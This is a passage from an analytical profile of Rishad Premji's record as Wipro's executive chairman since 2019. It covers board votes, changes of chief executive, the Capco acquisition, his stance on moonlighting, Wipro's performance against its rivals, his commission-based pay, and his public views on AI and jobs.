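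Vittal's reappointment passed only because of the promoters' votes. It was a special resolution, which required 75 per cent support, and about 52 per cent of the outside votes favoured it. This weakens the argument that independent directors provided a separate check on Rishad's rise, since the family could keep a director in office even when nearly half the outside votes went against her. It does not show that Vittal, Ganguly or anyone else on the board deferred to the family.

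A breakdown of the 2019 vote would show whether outside investors supported Rishad as chairman as strongly as they had supported him as a director, but not that they had the power to refuse him. It is still unclear who in the promoter group decided how the family's trusts and companies voted their shares, which the documents governing those entities would show. If Azim Premji controlled all those votes, Rishad needed only his father's consent, but if the Foundation's board could direct some of them independently, it had a real chance to reject Rishad. Wipro used an ordinary resolution again when his term came up for renewal in 2024.

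## Record and public views as chairman since July 2019

Wipro described Premji's job as executive chairman in most detail in 2024, when it asked shareholders to reappoint him. Wipro's *Notice of Annual General Meeting (“AGM”) and Integrated Annual Report* (2024) lists nine duties, four of which concern the board. He presides at its meetings, evaluates the directors and works with the nomination committee on who should succeed them. He helps the chief executive balance current performance against long-term investments and build relationships with customers, "including on large deals". He also represents Wipro to governments and industry bodies, and is responsible for an inclusive culture and leading on sustainability.

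None of these duties puts him in charge of operations, and he usually stays out of them in public. At the shareholders' meeting in July 2025, he passed questions about strategy to the chief executive, Srini Pallia, and questions about the accounts to the chief financial officer, Aparna Iyer, according to the transcript from Wipro (2025). He was not among the five executives Wipro (2026) listed for its July 2026 call with analysts. When Angan Guha agreed to return in December 2026 to run one of Wipro's American units, Business Standard's *Angan Guha rejoins Wipro as CEO of its Americas 2 unit* (2026) reported that Guha would answer to Pallia.

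The division between ownership and management is less clear on strategy. Wipro says in its current profile of Premji that he works closely with the leadership team to guide the company's direction. Both chief executives appointed since 2019 reported to him, and in 2020 he briefly ran the company himself.

### Three chief executives

In January 2020, six months after Premji became chairman, Abidali Neemuchwala announced that he would step down because of family commitments. The board replaced him with Thierry Delaporte, the chief operating officer of the French IT company Capgemini. Premji oversaw daily operations from 1 June, when Neemuchwala left, until Delaporte started on 6 July.

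Delaporte resigned in April 2024, more than a year before his five-year term was due to end. The board replaced him with Pallia, who had spent over three decades at Wipro. It had hired Delaporte from outside to change the company, so its choice of an insider suggests that the directors wanted something different the second time. Premji chaired the board for both appointments and bears more responsibility for them than for anything else Wipro did in the period, though how strongly he argued for either man is not public.

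In May 2024, shareholders approved a $4.33 million payment to Delaporte on his departure. Business Standard reported that 10.31 per cent of the votes were against it, and that the promoters' holding of almost 73 per cent helped it pass. If the promoters voted all their shares in favour, at least 38 per cent of the other votes opposed the payment. In the same ballot, 99.83 per cent of the votes supported Pallia's appointment.

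### Capco

In March 2021 Wipro agreed to buy Capco, a London-based consultancy for banks and other financial firms, for $1.45 billion, by far its largest acquisition. Capco advised banks on what to change, and Wipro hoped to win more of the resulting work of building and running their systems.

Delaporte, who had been chief executive for eight months, presented the deal to the public. Premji had overseen acquisitions for most of the previous decade and chaired the board when Wipro bought Capco, so he shares responsibility for the purchase, though his part in the negotiations is not documented. When a shareholder asked about it in July 2025, he said Capco had "worked out well for us" and had been Wipro's best-performing unit the year before, growing by 6.6 per cent. Wipro's IT services revenue fell by 2.3 per cent in the same year at constant exchange rates.

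Das (2026), in *Can Srini Pallia Revive Wipro?*, listed Capco's slow start among Wipro's significant problems, along with weakness across the banking, financial services and insurance business, which brings in 34 per cent of revenue. One good year does not answer that criticism. A better test would compare the $1.45 billion Wipro paid for Capco with Capco's profits since 2021 and the value of the contracts its consultants brought to the rest of Wipro.

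### The dispute over second jobs

During the pandemic, remote work made it easier for Indian technology workers to take a second job without telling their employer. On 20 August 2022 Premji wrote on Twitter that this "moonlighting" was "cheating - plain and simple". A month later he told a management conference that Wipro had found 300 employees working for its competitors and dismissed them.

At the conference he also distinguished between open and secret outside work, which his tweet had not done. He said employees could talk openly with the company about playing in a band or working on a project at the weekend, but that secretly working for a rival was a violation of integrity.

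Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, replied that an employment contract covers a set number of hours and that what people do afterwards is their own business. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state for IT, said that companies' efforts to stop employees from working on their own ventures were bound to fail, but that second jobs should not breach a contract. These are good objections to the tweet, but they are much weaker against the dismissals, because someone who works for two competitors can hardly avoid a conflict of interest. The figure of 300 comes from Premji himself and amounted to little more than 0.1 per cent of Wipro's staff, so it is poor evidence that the practice was common.

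The chairman announced the dismissals himself and became the public face of the policy, although management normally handles such matters. His formal duties include the company's culture, but this was one of the clearest cases of him speaking as an executive rather than as the owners' representative.

### Wipro and its rivals

Wipro's financial year ends in March, so 2018–19 was the last full year before Premji became chairman. The table compares that year with 2024–25 for Wipro and its three largest Indian competitors. Revenue is in dollars, and Wipro's covers IT services only. The change in net profit is in rupees. Share prices are approximate and run from the end of July 2019 to the end of March 2025. They are adjusted for bonus shares but exclude dividends.

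| Company | Revenue 2018–19 | Revenue 2024–25 | Change in revenue | Change in net profit | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | $20.9bn | $30.2bn | +44% | +54% | +65% |
| Infosys | $11.8bn | $19.3bn | +63% | +73% | +100% |
| HCLTech | $8.6bn | $13.8bn | +60% | +72% | +210% |
| Wipro | $8.1bn | $10.5bn | +29% | +46% | +95% |

Wipro came last on both revenue and profit. Its shares did better than those of TCS, partly because they were much cheaper relative to profits in 2019. By 3 June 2026 they had fallen to 206.79 rupees, according to Angel One's *Wipro CEO Srinivas Pallia Earns ₹49.6 Crore in FY26* (2026). That was about a fifth lower than in March 2025 but roughly 55 per cent higher than when Premji took over.

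Most of Wipro's growth came in one year, 2021–22, when revenue rose by 27 per cent, partly because of the Capco acquisition. Revenue peaked at $11.2 billion in 2022–23 and then fell for two years, while all three rivals kept growing.

In 2025–26 Wipro's revenue rose by 4 per cent in rupees and its net income by 0.5 per cent, according to InvestyWise's *Wipro Announces Financial Results for Q4 and Fiscal Year 2026*. People Matters' *Infosys CEO takes home ₹82.6 crore after revenue crosses $20 billion* reported that Infosys passed $20 billion in revenue that year. Malik (2026), in *Wipro's Q1 FY27 profit nearly flat at Rs 3,352 crore*, put Wipro's revenue for April to June 2026 at about 245 billion rupees, 10.6 per cent more than a year earlier, and its profit at 33.5 billion, almost unchanged. Profit was 4.3 per cent lower than in the previous quarter, according to Business Today's *Wipro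 Q1 earnings* (2026). The rise in revenue overstates the growth of the existing business, because Wipro earns most of its money abroad and the rupee had weakened, and because in December 2025 it completed the purchase of a technology unit from Harman, an American electronics company.

Das described a turnaround that investors had awaited for more than a decade, through three chief executives, while competitors pulled ahead. The article quotes one view that Wipro has enough ideas, some bolder than its rivals', but has yet to prove that it can carry them out quickly and consistently.

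In July 2025, Premji defended Wipro's performance by pointing out that in 2024–25 net income had risen by 18.9 per cent, the operating margin had improved to 17.1 per cent, and the business had generated nearly $2 billion in cash. He attributed weak demand to tariffs and political uncertainty, which had led customers to focus on cutting costs. Business Standard noted that HCLTech's chief executive had described the economy in similar terms that week. But HCLTech had grown in the same market, so weak demand alone does not explain why Wipro shrank.

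Pallia's supporters can cite new contracts. Das reported that Wipro's large-deal bookings had risen by 45.4 per cent, and that an agreement with the Singapore food company Olam was worth $1 billion over eight years, with $800 million of it committed. Wipro will earn revenue from these contracts only as it does the work, and Pallia himself said that only the numbers would show how well he had done.

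Wipro's decline began before Premji became chairman, since HCLTech had already overtaken it. But by then he had been Wipro's chief strategy officer for more than eight years. Between 2010–11 and 2018–19, Infosys almost doubled its revenue while Wipro's grew by about 56 per cent. He did not run sales in either job, but he can fairly be judged on the choice of chief executives, the time the board gave them and the large investments it approved. By those standards the Delaporte years count against him, because Wipro made its biggest acquisition in that period and its revenue was still shrinking at the end. Pallia's results are still too mixed to show whether he was a better choice.

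### Reappointment and pay

Premji's first term ended on 30 July 2024. At the annual meeting on 18 July, shareholders reappointed him for another five years, to 30 July 2029. The board had recommended him, saying that after 17 years at Wipro he had credibility with investors, customers and employees and could "find the right balance between ownership and management".

As in 2019, the promoters could pass the resolution alone. At the same meeting, Azim Premji won re-election as a director with 99.864 per cent of about 4.6 billion votes, according to Wipro's filed results. Rishad does not have to stand again before 2029, because the executive chairman is exempt from the rule that makes some directors retire and seek re-election each year. Pallia, the chief executive, is not exempt and had to stand in 2025.

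The 2024 terms allow a fixed salary of between 50 million and 120 million rupees a year. Premji also receives a commission of 0.35 per cent of any increase in Wipro's consolidated net profit over the previous year, so a rise of 10 billion rupees would earn him 35 million rupees. He gets no commission if profit falls, but he does not pay anything back.

| Financial year | Change in Wipro's net profit | Premji's total pay |
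|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | +13.2% | $1,819,022 |
| 2022–23 | −7.1% | $951,353 |
| 2023–24 | −2.7% | $769,456 |
| 2024–25 | +18.9% | $1.6 million |
| 2025–26 | +0.5% | $773,213 |

The commission explains most of these swings. Shinde reported in *Wipro chairman Rishad Premji's compensation down 50% as profits fall* that he received no commission for 2022–23. Two years later, Deccan Herald's *Rishad Premji’s pay doubles; still no match to that of Wipro CEO* put his pay at $1.6 million, and a shareholder at the July 2025 meeting complained about the size of the rise. Iyer replied that the rise followed from the growth in profit. Profit had risen by about 20.9 billion rupees, which gives a commission of about 73 million rupees. In 2025–26 profit hardly grew, and his pay fell by nearly half, as People Matters reported.

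This formula pays as much for recovered profit as for new growth. Net profit fell from 122.2 billion rupees in 2021–22 to 110.5 billion in 2023–24, then rose to 131.4 billion in 2024–25, so more than half of that rise only reversed the earlier fall. If profit had grown steadily from 122.2 billion to 131.4 billion over the same period, the formula would have paid about 32 million rupees in total instead of 73 million.

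Basing Premji's bonus on a single year's change in profit also fits poorly with his duty to help the chief executive weigh current performance against the company's long-term health. Pallia's commission uses the same formula. The sums are modest for a company of Wipro's size, however. Outlook Business reported that Pallia earned $5.29 million in 2025–26, almost seven times as much as Premji, and that Premji received no stock options.

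### AI, clients and jobs

At the shareholders' meeting on 15 July 2026, Premji called AI "one of the most fundamental shifts of our time". He said clients had moved beyond pilot projects and were building AI into their main business processes, although the IT industry as a whole remained cautious and focused on costs. Rediff's *Rishad Premji On How AI Is Transforming Wipro's Client Operations* (2026) reported that Wipro had used AI to shorten its own planning and the closing of its accounts, and that it was giving staff advanced training and creating new roles for working with AI.

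A year earlier, he had said that Wipro had worked with large cloud companies to build over 200 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One internal system processed more than 10,000 employee medical claims a month without human handling. Nearly all employees had taken a basic course in generative AI, and 87,000 had taken further training. Wipro was also working with 63 colleges on what they taught, to better prepare graduates for work.

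Premji's account of clients' progress with AI is partly a sales message, because Wipro earns money when clients move from pilots to large-scale use. He had predicted that move in NDTV's *2026 Will Be The Year AI Moves From Pilots To Scale*. He was more careful at Davos in January 2026, where, according to Storyboard18's *Davos 2026* (2026), he said that most organisations were still applying AI to simple, contained tasks and that changing whole businesses would take time. Even if large-scale use is now bringing Wipro much new work, it had not raised profit by the quarter that ended in June 2026.

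In July 2025, a shareholder asked Premji whether Wipro would cut staff, as Microsoft and Google had. He spoke about retraining and keeping employees "relevant", but did not forecast how many people Wipro would need. He later argued at Davos that AI would not necessarily reduce employment or revenue, because work would shift to areas such as data and advice.

Wipro's technology chief said AI had saved as much work as 20,000 employees do and that Wipro had moved those employees to other tasks, according to Free Press Journal's *Wipro AI Initiatives Boost Productivity Equivalent To 20,000 Employees, Says CTO*. Those employees make up more than 8 per cent of its workforce. Wipro can keep redeploying employees on this scale only if it finds enough new business. Otherwise, the most likely result is less hiring, which would mainly affect new graduates.

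In 2018, Premji predicted that headcount would soon stop being a useful measure. That had not happened at Wipro by March 2025. Its workforce had grown by 36 per cent since March 2019, from about 171,000 to 233,000, while revenue had grown by 29 per cent, so Wipro employed more people for each dollar it earned. AI may still make his prediction come true.

### Responsible AI and the family's investments

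Premji addressed responsible AI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *Wipro's Rishad Premji says AI value lies in solving real-world problems* (Sharma, 2026) reports his view that technology creates real value only when people apply it responsibly to real problems at scale. This is more a principle about business value than a position on regulation, and it is much less specific than his 2018 objection to India's draft data law.

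Others at Wipro have been more explicit about the risks of AI. When a shareholder asked about ethical AI in July 2025, Pallia replied that it had to be "ethical, responsible, reliable and secure" and that Wipro had built safeguards into its AI platform. The company's 2025–26 annual report warned of biased or flawed algorithms, uncertain regulation and AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Free Press Journal's *Wipro Flags Rising AI Risks, Warns Of Legal & Financial Impact*. Listed companies publish such warnings partly to protect themselves legally, so the warnings are weak evidence of the chairman's own views.

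The family also has money in AI through Premji Invest, an investment firm whose only backer is an endowment funded by Azim Premji. The firm has invested in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and in Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Business Standard's *Azim Premji puts $1.5 billion into venture firm to back AI, hardware* (December 2026) reported that the endowment had committed $1.5 billion to the firm's fifth fund, which plans to back about 25 companies. The returns help pay for the Azim Premji Foundation's work.

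Wipro also has a commercial tie to Anthropic. In June 2026 it opened a centre to help clients use Claude, according to Odisha Diary's *Wipro Advances Enterprise AI Leadership with an Applied AI Center of Excellence* (2026). There is no evidence that the investment influenced this arrangement or that Rishad Premji chose the investment. But he sits on the Foundation's board and chairs Wipro, and both stand to gain if businesses adopt AI as quickly as he expects.
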